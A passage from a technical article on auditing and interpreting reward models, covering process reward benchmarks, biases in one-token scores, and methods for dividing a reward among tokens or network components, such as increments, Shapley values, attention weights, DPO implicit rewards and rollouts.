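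They first tried using the maximum itself. The model soon gave meaningful predictions only at the last prefix and a trivial value at all earlier ones. Training had produced something close to the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem.

LCA averages 40.2 on ProcessBench with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both are below TCRM's 44.9, but the training data and base models differ. When Jia and colleagues trained ImplicitPRM in their own setup, it reached 32.5 and 30.9, compared with 43.2 in Nikulkov's table. If the setup can shift one method's score by more than ten points, TCRM's 1.7-point lead over ImplicitPRM is weak evidence that TCRM is better.

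In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues took solutions with human step labels and derived each solution's overall label from its steps, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as wrong. At its best setting of α, their method came close to a model trained on the step labels. This suggests that misleading final answers cause much of the gap, although the experiment used different data and a different base model.

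Models that write out an analysis before judging each step score much higher. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 74.3 for its 4-billion-parameter model and 75.8 for its 14-billion-parameter model. The best result in its comparison is 87.9, from prompting o1-mini, a general reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, to act as a critic. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds Qwen2.5-Math-PRM strongest overall among the models it compares, and attributes this to large-scale step supervision.

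GPRM also differs from a running score by reading the steps after the one it is judging. Zhang and colleagues argue that some steps look like mistakes until later reasoning uses them, for example when a solution explores a detour and then corrects course. Their model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. A causal reward model can't use later steps in its prefix scores, however well it is trained.

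### Auditing a general reward model

The two TCRM models in the table share a base model and a training method, but the one trained on Skywork's general preference pairs scores 23.7, while the one trained on mathematical outcomes scores 44.9. Smoothness doesn't explain the difference, since the general model's halfway scores are good forecasts on held-out preference pairs. The general model can also judge complete solutions to some extent. The Llama version in Nikulkov's main results scored 67.2 on the mathematics section of RewardBench 2. But the general model's scores don't fall reliably at the step where a solution goes wrong.

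An auditor therefore can't treat a fall in a general reward model's score as evidence of an error in the text, or a steady score as evidence that there is none. A prompted critic is a better tool for finding errors. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, averaged 32.6 when asked to criticise solutions.

Auditors usually want to know what the reward model responds to, which F1 doesn't measure. If the model misses a wrong step, the trajectory should be flat there. It is more useful to locate the errors independently, with an expert or a strong critic, and then check whether the score changes at those points. If it doesn't, the auditor can compare the final rewards of the faulty response and a corrected one. Similar rewards would mean that the model missed the error, while a clear gap would mean that the penalty came later.

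It is less clear how often falls in reward coincide with factual errors in ordinary conversation, because ProcessBench covers only mathematics. There are also few specialised models to compare against; *LSR-Ben* (2026) identifies only two open process reward models trained exclusively on non-mathematical reasoning.

### Scoring every one-token answer

A trajectory covers one response, but very short responses are few enough to score them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine ranked in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard.

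Each token counts as a whole answer, so its score is closer to that of a closed prefix than to the running score after the first word of a longer response. This avoids the problem of untrained positions, but most of these one-token answers are still unlike anything in preference data, because a vocabulary includes word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

The models disagreed considerably, including two from the same developer. The one based on Gemma 2 gave its highest score to "LOVE", while the one based on Llama 3.2 gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mainly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mainly code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Words for minority groups also scored near the bottom in both models. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalise the words themselves because they occur mostly in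 rejected responses in the training data.

EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, allows a comparison between reward models and people. On about 7,500 items, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Visitors ranked the item "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, so moderate disagreement is unsurprising, but those differences hardly explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

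The prompt's framing also affects the scores. Christian and colleagues measured how steeply the score changes with a word's emotional tone, using a word list that rates tone from −5 to 5. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, scores changed more steeply among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, though only five models showed this. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both, so the two rankings weren't mirror images.

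The evidence that reward models overvalue common words is more mixed. More frequent words scored higher in ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with emotional tone held constant. The effect then appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". It is fairly consistent for "worst" and weak for "best".

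One-token scores also don't predict how a word will score in a longer answer. For the "greatest thing" prompt, a search over three-token responses found that "LIFE" between a bold marker and a full stop scored 9.4 with the Gemma model. The best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced some of the differences to the language models the reward models were built from. They used 54 prompts, half positive and half negative, and a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts the pattern reversed. The groups differed by about 0.4 standard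 deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect.

The language models showed the same split before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of these words as answers. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two shrank early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with other amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

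A high score for "freedom" as a first word can therefore come partly from the base model and not only from the preference labels. One way to find out how much the base model contributes is to score the same words with a second reward model, trained on the same preference pairs but from a different base.

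## Why a jump at a token is not that token's effect

Suppose a user asks how a film was, and the assistant answers "not bad". An invented reward model gives these scores (the end token is left out for simplicity):

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Empty response | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| bad | −2.0 |
| not bad | +1.0 |

The running score goes from 0 to −0.2 to +1.0, so the increments are −0.2 for "not" and +1.2 for "bad". A display coloured by increments would show "bad" in green and "not" in faint red, even though "not" turns an insult into mild praise. The scores are all correct, but readers are likely to mistake each increment for the token's effect on the phrase's score.

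### Three questions about one token

An increment measures how much the score changed when the token was added, which is different from how much the final reward would change without the token. Removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the reward from +1.0 to −2.0, so the effect of "not" is +3.0. Removing "bad" instead lowers the reward to −0.2, so the effect of "bad" is +1.2. These two effects add up to 4.2, although the reward for the whole response is only 1.0.

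An alternative is to divide the 1.0 fairly between the two words. The standard method, the Shapley value, gives +1.4 to "not" and −0.4 to "bad".

| Question | Measure | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the score move when the token arrived? | Increment | −0.2 | +1.2 | 1.0 |
| How would the final reward change without it? | Removal | +3.0 | +1.2 | 4.2 |
| What is its fair share? | Shapley value | +1.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

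The three measures disagree only because the words interact. On their own, "not" changes the score by −0.2 and "bad" by −2.0, so without an interaction the pair would score −2.2. It scores +1.0, and the 3.2-point difference comes from the interaction. Increments assign all 3.2 points to the later word, removal assigns them in full to each word, and the Shapley value splits them equally.

Removal can also give too little credit. Suppose a response states the correct date twice, and one mention raises the reward by 3 points but a second adds nothing. Deleting either mention leaves the reward unchanged, so removal gives each zero credit, even though deleting both would lower the reward by 3 points. The increments are 3 for the first mention and 0 for the second, while the Shapley values are 1.5 each.

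### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised this value in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a group among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are tokens, and v(S) is the score of the text containing only the tokens in set S.

To compute it, let the tokens join the text one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score changes when token i joins. The Shapley value of token i is the average change over all possible orders:

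φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the tokens in S, and no others, join before i. Each token keeps its place in the sentence whenever it joins, so adding "not" after "bad" still produces "not bad".

Two tokens have only two possible orders:

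| Order of joining | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| "bad", then "not" | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | +1.4 | −0.4 |

The first row contains the increments. A running score therefore does the same calculation as the Shapley value, but only for the left-to-right order, one of the n! possible orders.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, study what happens when some orders count more than others. The ordinary Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four conditions:

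- Efficiency: the credits sum to the total, minus the score of the empty set.
- Linearity: if the score is a weighted sum of two scores, the credits are the same weighted sum.
- Nullity: a token that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two tokens that always add the same amount get the same credit.

Any weighting of the orders satisfies the first three conditions, so increments satisfy them too. Unequal weights can break symmetry, as the repeated date shows. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage when one feature is known to cause another, because equal shares would not show which came first.

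The order in which features are added can change which one looks most important. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A person's sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. With the same network and data, sex had the largest value when the calculation had to add age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status and education.

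An exact Shapley value needs a score for every subset of the tokens, which means 1,024 texts for a ten-token response and more than a million for a twenty-token one. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's score this way, and reduces the computation by grouping tokens into phrases or sentences and approximating the values. Restricting the orders in which tokens are added can also help. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that asymmetric Shapley values are sometimes quick to compute exactly when ordinary ones are intractable. If left to right is the only order, one pass through a causal reward model is enough.

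Shapley values also depend on how missing tokens are represented. Cao and colleagues replace them with blanks, but note that sampling the missing text from the policy would be better in principle. In the example, "bad" alone could score differently from a blank followed by "bad". An average over the words a policy might put before "bad" would differ again, since one of those words is "not". Text with gaps may also be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Increments avoid this difficulty because they only compare prefixes of the actual response.

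### How the order shifts credit

Left-to-right order gives too little credit to a token that sets up a later gain. "Not" gets −0.2, although the response would lose 3 points without it, and "bad" gets the credit. The same can happen over longer distances. A program may import a library on its first line and use it forty lines later, or a proof may open with a clever choice of variable. If the score rises only when the library or variable becomes useful, the tokens written at that point get the credit.

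If the prefix score accurately forecasts the final reward, the set-up gets more of the credit when the gain that follows is more predictable. Suppose that after "not" the policy writes "bad" half the time, for a reward of +1.0, and "good" half the time, for −1.4. The forecast after "not" is then −0.2, as in the table. If the policy writes "bad" 90% of the time instead, the forecast rises to 0.76. As long as "not" is a rare opening, the score before it stays close to 0, so the increments become about +0.76 for "not" and +0.24 for "bad".

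The penalty for a predictable error also shifts to earlier tokens, which can mislead an auditor. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reward is 4 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, and the policy answers correctly 70% of the time. The forecast starts at 2.8. If the policy writes "Sydney" 95% of the time after opening with "The obvious answer is", the forecast falls to 0.2 at the end of that opening, then to 0 at "Sydney". The opening gets −2.6 and the wrong answer only −0.2, so an auditor who looks for the biggest drop will flag the opening, which contains no error, instead of "Sydney".

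This complicates a use that Nikulkov proposes for increments. He expects a safety-focused reward model to give negative increments to unsafe content and suggests that unexpected increments could reveal problems in training. But if a response to a dangerous request begins "Sure, here's how", most of the drop in reward may come before any unsafe content appears. Small increments on the instructions themselves wouldn't show that the model fails to penalize them.

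### When left to right is the right order

There is a good argument for left-to-right order when the question is about the policy's choices. The policy chose "not" before "bad" was there, so "not" should be judged by whether it raised or lowered the expected final reward. If the policy then writes "bad" and "good" equally often, "not" was slightly worse than average, so −0.2 is correct. The +1.2 for "bad" also makes sense, because after "not", "bad" led to +1.0 and "good" would have led to −1.4.

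Frye and colleagues use a single time order for data that arrive in sequence. They trained a network to detect seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so a recording is either entirely seizure or has none, and the later steps largely repeat the information in the earlier ones. When they used time order, the importance of a step fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. Ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole recording, because no moment is systematically more informative than another.

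For each t, Frye and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the first t steps. The classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the time-ordered values, so that total measures how well one can predict the label from the data so far. The same argument supports a reward model's running score, provided the prefix scores are good forecasts.

An editor revising the finished text can delete "not" and keep "bad", so the relevant effect for the editor is the +3.0 from removing "not".

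### Checking a jump by rewriting

To test how much a suspected span contributes to the final reward, one can rewrite it, leave every other word unchanged, and score the complete response again. Because this test compares only final rewards, it also works for an ordinary reward model whose prefix scores are mostly noise.

The result depends on the replacement. Deleting "not" shows an effect of +3.0, but if "very bad" scores −2.5, replacing "not" with "very" shows an effect of +3.5. Trying several replacements helps because a change that appears with all of them is more likely to come from the original span than from one odd substitute.

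Keeping the rest of the text fixed is easy when changing a single word but hard when changing a quality such as politeness, which usually requires a language model to rewrite the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when asked to change something else. To test the effect on reward, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. A review's first letter should have almost no effect on its reward. Yet one misspelled review scored −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, so comparing the review with a single rewrite would wrongly attribute to the vowel a 2-point loss that came from the typos.

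Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version so that it began with a vowel again. This third version had no typos and scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Over many reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

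The method provably works under two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of accidental changes in both directions, and those changes must add the same amount of reward regardless of the rest of the text. The second assumption rules out some interactions of the "not bad" kind, such as when correcting a typo adds more reward in a formal letter than in a chat message. The proof concerns averages over many responses, so for a single response it's safer to generate several pairs of rewrites.

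The correction also matters for real reward models. Reber and colleagues compared the average rewards of responses with and without an attribute, then repeated the measurement with double rewrites. The simple averages gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrites did, so the researchers suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing simple averages. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fein and colleagues found that padding a correct answer affected the choices of all five reward models they tested.

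### An early example with GPT-J

In 2024, researchers studied a preference model (another name for a reward model) by combining internal measurements with edited responses. The model was based on GPT-J, a 2021 language model, and trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable in the text, such as a URL.

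The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each. They took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps and shortlisted 300 features using an approximation that takes little compute. They then switched those features off one at a time and measured how the final reward changed. They also wrote short responses to test what the most influential features seemed to represent.

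Some results were undesirable. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." raised the reward, though the words add nothing to the answer. URLs lowered the reward, and responses with made-up URLs scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

The "No problem" feature became active only when "Thank you" came earlier in the text. This is another interaction, so a running score might credit "No problem" with a gain that depends on both phrases. Removing either phrase alone would eliminate that gain, so separate removal tests would make each phrase look responsible for it.

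Other edits changed more than the researchers intended. "I don't know" scored lower than "Paris is the capital of France.", but part of the gap came from the second response's full stop, because the model gave higher scores to responses that ended with punctuation. Shortening a response can cause the same problem if it removes the final punctuation.

Switching off features didn't fully explain the effects either. Turning off the five most influential URL features still left a reward gap between responses with and without URLs. In the "Thank you" tests, switching off features returned the reward to the plain answer's level in only some cases.

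We can conclude little about current reward models from these findings. The model studied scored preferred responses only about 1.4 points higher than rejected ones on average, even on its training data. The test responses were also unusual, since an assistant in the training data would rarely, if ever, have said both "Thank you" and "No problem!" in one answer. The model may behave more sensibly on ordinary text. The study is more useful as an example of method, because editing the text revealed both real effects and where the proposed explanations failed.

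### Checking a jump with rollouts

Rollouts test whether a token changed the expected final reward. One samples many continuations from the prefix just before the token and many from the prefix that includes it, then compares the two groups' mean final rewards. As with rewriting, the reward model scores only complete responses, so its scores for prefixes don't affect the result.

The difficulty is noise. If final rewards have a standard deviation of σ and each prefix gets m continuations, the standard error of the difference between the means is

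√(2σ² / m).

With σ = 2 and m = 128 continuations per prefix, the standard error of the difference is 0.25. A difference of 0.5 is two standard errors, the usual minimum for treating a result as more than chance. The number of continuations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 1 takes 32 per prefix and detecting a difference of 2 takes 8.

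128 continuations per prefix is a minimum, because if the true difference is exactly 0.5, the measured difference will be below 0.5 about half the time. Reaching two standard errors in 80% of attempts takes about 250 continuations per prefix.

Testing every token takes a lot of compute. A 200-token response has 200 unfinished prefixes, counting the empty one, so at 128 continuations each, the full test requires 25,600 continuations. If the response has ten sentences, comparing scores only at sentence ends requires 10 unfinished prefixes and 1,280 continuations. If the continuations average 100 tokens, the full test generates about 2.6 million tokens and the sentence test generates 128,000.

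Testing more positions also produces more false alarms. Even if no token had any effect, about 9 of the 200 differences would exceed two standard errors by chance. With ten sentences, the expected number is about 0.5. It's therefore more practical to use the running score to find one suspicious jump and then sample 256 new continuations from the prefixes on either side of it.

Rollouts can understate the difference between a token and its alternatives, because the policy may write the same token again when it continues from just before it. If it does so 90% of the time, a 5-point gap shows up as only 0.5 points. Forcing the comparison rollouts to start with a different token makes it possible to measure the full gap.

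Rollouts and rewriting can give different results without either being wrong. For "not", rollouts would give about −0.2 and deletion +3.0. In the Australian example, rollouts would confirm the 2.6 drop in the forecast at "The obvious answer is". But rewriting the finished response as "The answer is Sydney" would leave the reward at 0. The opening made a wrong answer more likely, but did not affect the score once the response said "Sydney".

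## Other ways to divide a score among tokens

Rewriting and rollouts test one span at a time, and using them on every token takes too much computation. Several other methods assign credit to every token at once. Most use the score of the complete response instead of the running score, so noisy prefix scores affect them less.

### Replacing a token with a blank

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, measure how much the reward changes when a null token, one with no content, takes a token's place. A reward model turns each token into an embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer. If E stands for the embeddings of the whole text, the influence of token i is

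I_i = R(E) − R(E with token i's embedding replaced by the null embedding).

This is the removal measure from the previous section, except that the text keeps its length. As with removal, the credits don't sum to the final reward.

Computing this exactly for a 400-token response takes 401 passes through the reward model. Wu and colleagues approximate it with

I_i ≈ g_i · (e_i − e_null),

where e_i is the token's embedding and g_i is the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes as each number in e_i changes. One backward pass yields the gradients for all the tokens. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, so the total is about three forward passes, however long the response is.

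The estimate assumes that the reward changes at the same rate from the real token to the null token. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 3, the null embedding is 0, and the reward is tanh(e), which climbs steeply near 0 and levels off at 1. Replacing the token lowers the reward by 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at 3, with a slope of about 0.01, so the estimate is only 0.03.

An older technique, integrated gradients, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the null embedding and the real one. With enough points, it gives 0.995 in the example. If all the embeddings move from null to real together, the credits also sum to the final reward minus the score of an all-null text. Each point requires a forward and backward pass.

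Wu and colleagues developed the method for training and applied it to process reward models. They spread the reward R_s of each step over its tokens:

token reward = R_s + η · w_i · R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / Σ |I_j|,

where the sum runs over the tokens in the step and η is 0.5. These token rewards don't sum to the step's reward either. A step with 20 tokens and a reward of 0.8 pays out 20.5 · 0.8 = 16.4 in total. The version in the CVPR conference proceedings claims an exact sum, but its formula also gives every token the full reward before adding a share.

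The absolute value discards the sign of the influence. In a step with a positive reward, a token that lowered the score still gets a bonus, and in a step with a negative reward, a token that raised the score can get the largest penalty. For an audit, the raw influence I_i is more informative than the token reward.

The token rewards seem to help in training. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% when the only reward was for the final answer. Adding the step rewards raised it to 50.6%, and spreading them over tokens raised it to 53.8%. This is indirect evidence that the influences carry information. Comparing them with random weights inside each step, and with exact replacement on a few responses, would test the credits more directly.

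Accuracy depends on the null token. It was 53.8% with the padding token, 52.5% with the average embedding of the vocabulary, 51.4% with an embedding of zeros and 50.3% with the end-of-turn token. The last figure is slightly below the accuracy with step rewards alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that an end-of-turn token in the middle of a step not only removes content but also signals a finished response, which is what the reward model learned to score.

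Two versions of the paper differ on what produced these numbers. In the conference version, Wu and colleagues compute the weights with a softmax and report 52.6% for the plain gradient and 53.8% for integrated gradients. A revised version gives the same two figures for signed and unsigned weights. Both versions report the same main results, although they also multiply the token rewards for this policy by different factors (0.1 and 1.0). It is therefore unclear which formula produced the gain.

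### Attention weights

An earlier method, from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), divides the final reward according to the reward model's attention and needs almost no extra computation. In the last layer, attention weights determine how much information the final position takes from each earlier position. The method averages these weights over the layer's attention heads, rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, and multiplies each by the final reward.

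The credits sum to the final reward because the weights sum to 1. In the "not bad" example, where the reward is 1.0, if the final position's attention weights were 0.3 on "not" and 0.7 on "bad", their credits would be 0.3 and 0.7.

Attention weights are never negative, so every credit has the same sign as the final reward. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't show that one part of a response helped and another part hurt. The sign is also partly arbitrary, because subtracting 2 from every score for the prompt would turn the credits in the example into −0.3 and −0.7 without changing any preference.

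A large weight also doesn't mean that the token itself mattered. By the last layer, the hidden state at a full stop may contain a summary of the whole sentence, and the final position can draw on that summary without attending to the words. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the final full stop of a film review gets much of the attention credit, while the words that express an opinion get almost none. They also point out that much of the relevant processing happens in earlier layers, which this method ignores.

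Chan and colleagues compared their attention-based credits with an even split of the reward over all tokens, which contains no information about which tokens mattered. When they trained a dialogue model, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single reward at the end, 6.44 with the even split and 6.55 with attention weights. The even split achieved about 86% of the gain from attention weights. Attention had a larger advantage over the even split on film reviews, where the averages were 7.21, 6.60 and 8.32 in the same order. A training gain alone is weak evidence that a method credits the right tokens, since giving the reward earlier can also help.

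### Approximate Shapley values

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives tokens positive and negative credits that sum to the total score. To avoid scoring every combination of tokens, it computes Owen values, which approximate Shapley values using a predefined grouping of the tokens.

When nine tokens form three phrases of three, the calculation finds a token's credit by trying every combination of tokens within its phrase, while keeping or blanking each of the other two phrases as a whole. Doing this for all nine tokens requires 80 different texts instead of 512. SCAR uses nested groups from a grammatical parser, or whole sentences in longer responses. The number of texts then grows with the square of the number of units instead of doubling with each added unit.

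Owen values still sum to the full reward minus the score of a blank response. Cao and colleagues set the blank score to zero, which makes the credits sum to the final reward, but this baseline is arbitrary, as it was for increments.

The credits look sensible in the printed example, where the reward is a classifier's score for positive sentiment. In a sentence about scenes that were "disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "moving story", "disturbing to sit through" gets about −3.2 in total and "moving" gets +4.0. An attention-based split couldn't give those two parts opposite signs.

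Policies trained on these credits also did better than policies trained on attention credits. Language model judges preferred their summaries 60.3% of the time and their dialogue answers 54.9% of the time. But the version that gave every token its own credit produced less reward per hour of computation than attention did, and only the version that grouped tokens into phrases produced more. The extra computation for per-token credits matters less to an auditor who scores a few dozen responses than to a developer who needs credits throughout training.

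The main weakness is still the gaps in the text. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward model can score text with gaps meaningfully, but note that this assumption fails for rewards that only check a final answer. For example, a program that looks for "x = 2" can't judge half a derivation.

*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) raises a different objection, that Shapley values suit groups whose members have no order, whereas swapping two words usually changes a sentence's meaning. It therefore divides rewards among whole candidate responses rather than tokens. This objection doesn't rule out SCAR, which never rearranges the text, but the gaps are a more serious problem.

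*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes token scores from explanation methods and searches for the mixture that works best in training. Cao and colleagues describe this search as an outer loop around the reinforcement learning, a step that SCAR avoids. The mixture is a poor guide to how the reward model reached its score, because the search selects for how well the policy learns, not for how accurately the mixture describes the reward model.

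### The implicit reward of a tuned policy

Language models trained on preferences can provide token credits without a scalar head. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy π directly on preference pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with

β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the reference model, usually the policy before this training. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

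credit of token t = β log [π(y_t | x, y₁…y_(t−1)) / π₀(y_t | x, y₁…y_(t−1))].

The credits are therefore additive by construction. Here are some invented probabilities for the familiar answer, with β = 0.1:

| Token | Tuned policy π | Reference π₀ | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.029 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.059 |
| End token | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The total is 0.030, which is also β times the log ratio for the whole response. Computing it takes one forward pass through each of the two models.

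The more likely a token already was under the reference model, the less positive credit it can receive, though negative credit has no such limit. The reference model gives "is" a probability of 0.90, and no policy can raise that above 1, so "is" can receive at most 0.1 · log(1/0.9), or about 0.011.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive what a credit means when the policy is optimal under the usual penalty for straying from π₀:

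credit of token t = r_t + V(after token t) − V(before token t).

Here r_t is any reward the token receives directly, and V is the optimal policy's value function, including the penalty. If all the reward comes at the end, the credit for each earlier token is a change in a forecast, much like an increment from a well-trained reward model.

The formula also means that the credits can't show where in the text a reward was given. A reward of 4 points leads to the same optimal policy, and therefore the same credits, whether it is given at "Rome" or at the end token. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues treat two sets of token rewards as equivalent if they differ only by changes in some function of the text so far.

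*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses the same credits, assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. This assumption is mild if each token's reward can depend on the text before it, since increments already split any score this way. But many other splits also satisfy the assumption, so it isn't enough to determine which split is right.

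Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, examine the running total of the credits. After k tokens it equals

β log E[e^(r(y)/β) | x, y₁…y_k],

where r is the implicit reward of the complete response and π₀ writes everything after token k. This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rewards. It always lies between the mean reward of the possible continuations and the reward of the best one. A large β brings it closer to the mean and a small β brings it closer to the best.

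In the earlier dispute over average and best completions, one prefix led to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and the other always led to 4. If these were implicit rewards, the first prefix would score about 5.3 with β = 1 and about 1.7 with β = 10. The second would score 4 either way, so the choice of β decides which prefix ranks higher.

The identity follows from the fact that the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to 1, so it holds for any two language models that share a vocabulary, even if neither was trained on preference pairs. It doesn't guarantee that the implicit reward tracks quality, because that depends on training.

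Yuan and colleagues trained models on whole-solution labels and used them to choose among sampled solutions to mathematics problems. The models did better than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which needs step labels from rollouts, and adding those step labels to the training brought no improvement. However, finding the wrong step in a bad solution is harder than choosing a good solution, and on ProcessBench, which tests this, the models scored far below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

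Yuan and colleagues also found that leaving out the reference model π₀ reduced accuracy little or not at all when they started from a model that had already been through preference training. This halves the computation but makes the credits harder to interpret, because each credit is then just β times the log of the token's probability. A rare but correct name, for example, gets a low credit.

For an audit, the larger problem is that the credits describe the DPO policy, not the reward model being audited. Suppose a developer wants to know why a reward model gave one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. A DPO policy trained on the same preference pairs has different weights and may have learned different biases. Its credits for each answer sum to its own implicit reward, not to the reward model's score.

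The two rewards should agree in one case, when reinforcement learning against the audited reward model finds the exact optimum. The policy's log ratios would then sum to that model's reward plus a constant for the prompt. Real training stops short of the optimum, and one can measure the shortfall by scoring several responses to the same prompt both ways. If the differences in summed credits don't match the differences in final reward, the credits don't explain the reward model's scores.

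The credits can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracks which tokens have the largest implicit rewards. The ranking of all tokens moves towards the final ranking as training proceeds, but the top 20% of tokens has only limited overlap with the final top 20%. In a separate run that learned token credits explicitly, only 33.6% of the tokens in the early top 20% were also in the final top 20%, compared with 20% expected by chance. A list of the most important tokens may therefore depend on when training stopped.

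### Looking inside the reward model

Instead of dividing the score among tokens, one can divide it among the parts of the network. *reward-lens*, the software library that Nadaf released, does this at the last position. Each layer of a transformer has two components, an attention part and an MLP (a small network that processes each position separately), and each adds a vector to the hidden state. The final hidden state is the sum of these vectors and the original embedding. The head is linear, so the reward is also a sum:

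r = w·h_embedding + Σ (w·attention output + w·MLP output) + b,

where the sum runs over all the layers.

In the toy example from the first section, w = (0.5, −1, 2) and h = (2, 1, 1) gave a score of 2.0. If one component had added (1, 1, 0) and another (1, 0, 1), their contributions would be −0.5 and +2.5.

The split takes a single forward pass. Its terms sum to the final reward as long as the model's final normalisation step scales every term equally. For ArmoRM, the split is only approximate by default, because the library averages the weights of the 19 objectives instead of combining them according to the prompt.

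In Skywork's reward model, the largest contributions almost always came from the last few MLPs. The final MLP was among the top ten components in at least 192 of 200 preference pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness), and the same was true of ArmoRM. These results don't show which words mattered, because by that stage the last position contains information from the entire response.

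Nadaf then checked whether a component's contribution predicts how much the reward changes when that component is altered. For each of the 64 components, he replaced its activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected one, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in reward. He ranked the components once by the size of this change and once by the size of their contribution, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

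| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The contributions didn't predict the effects of swapping. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed the reward by 30.31.

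These correlations come from three preference pairs per model, one for each category. The abstract mentions about 695 pairs per model just before giving the means, but those are for other measurements, such as the ranking of components. Swapping all the components for a single pair took about half an hour, compared with ten seconds for computing the contributions. The result shows that the two measures can disagree, but it has too few examples to estimate how often they do.

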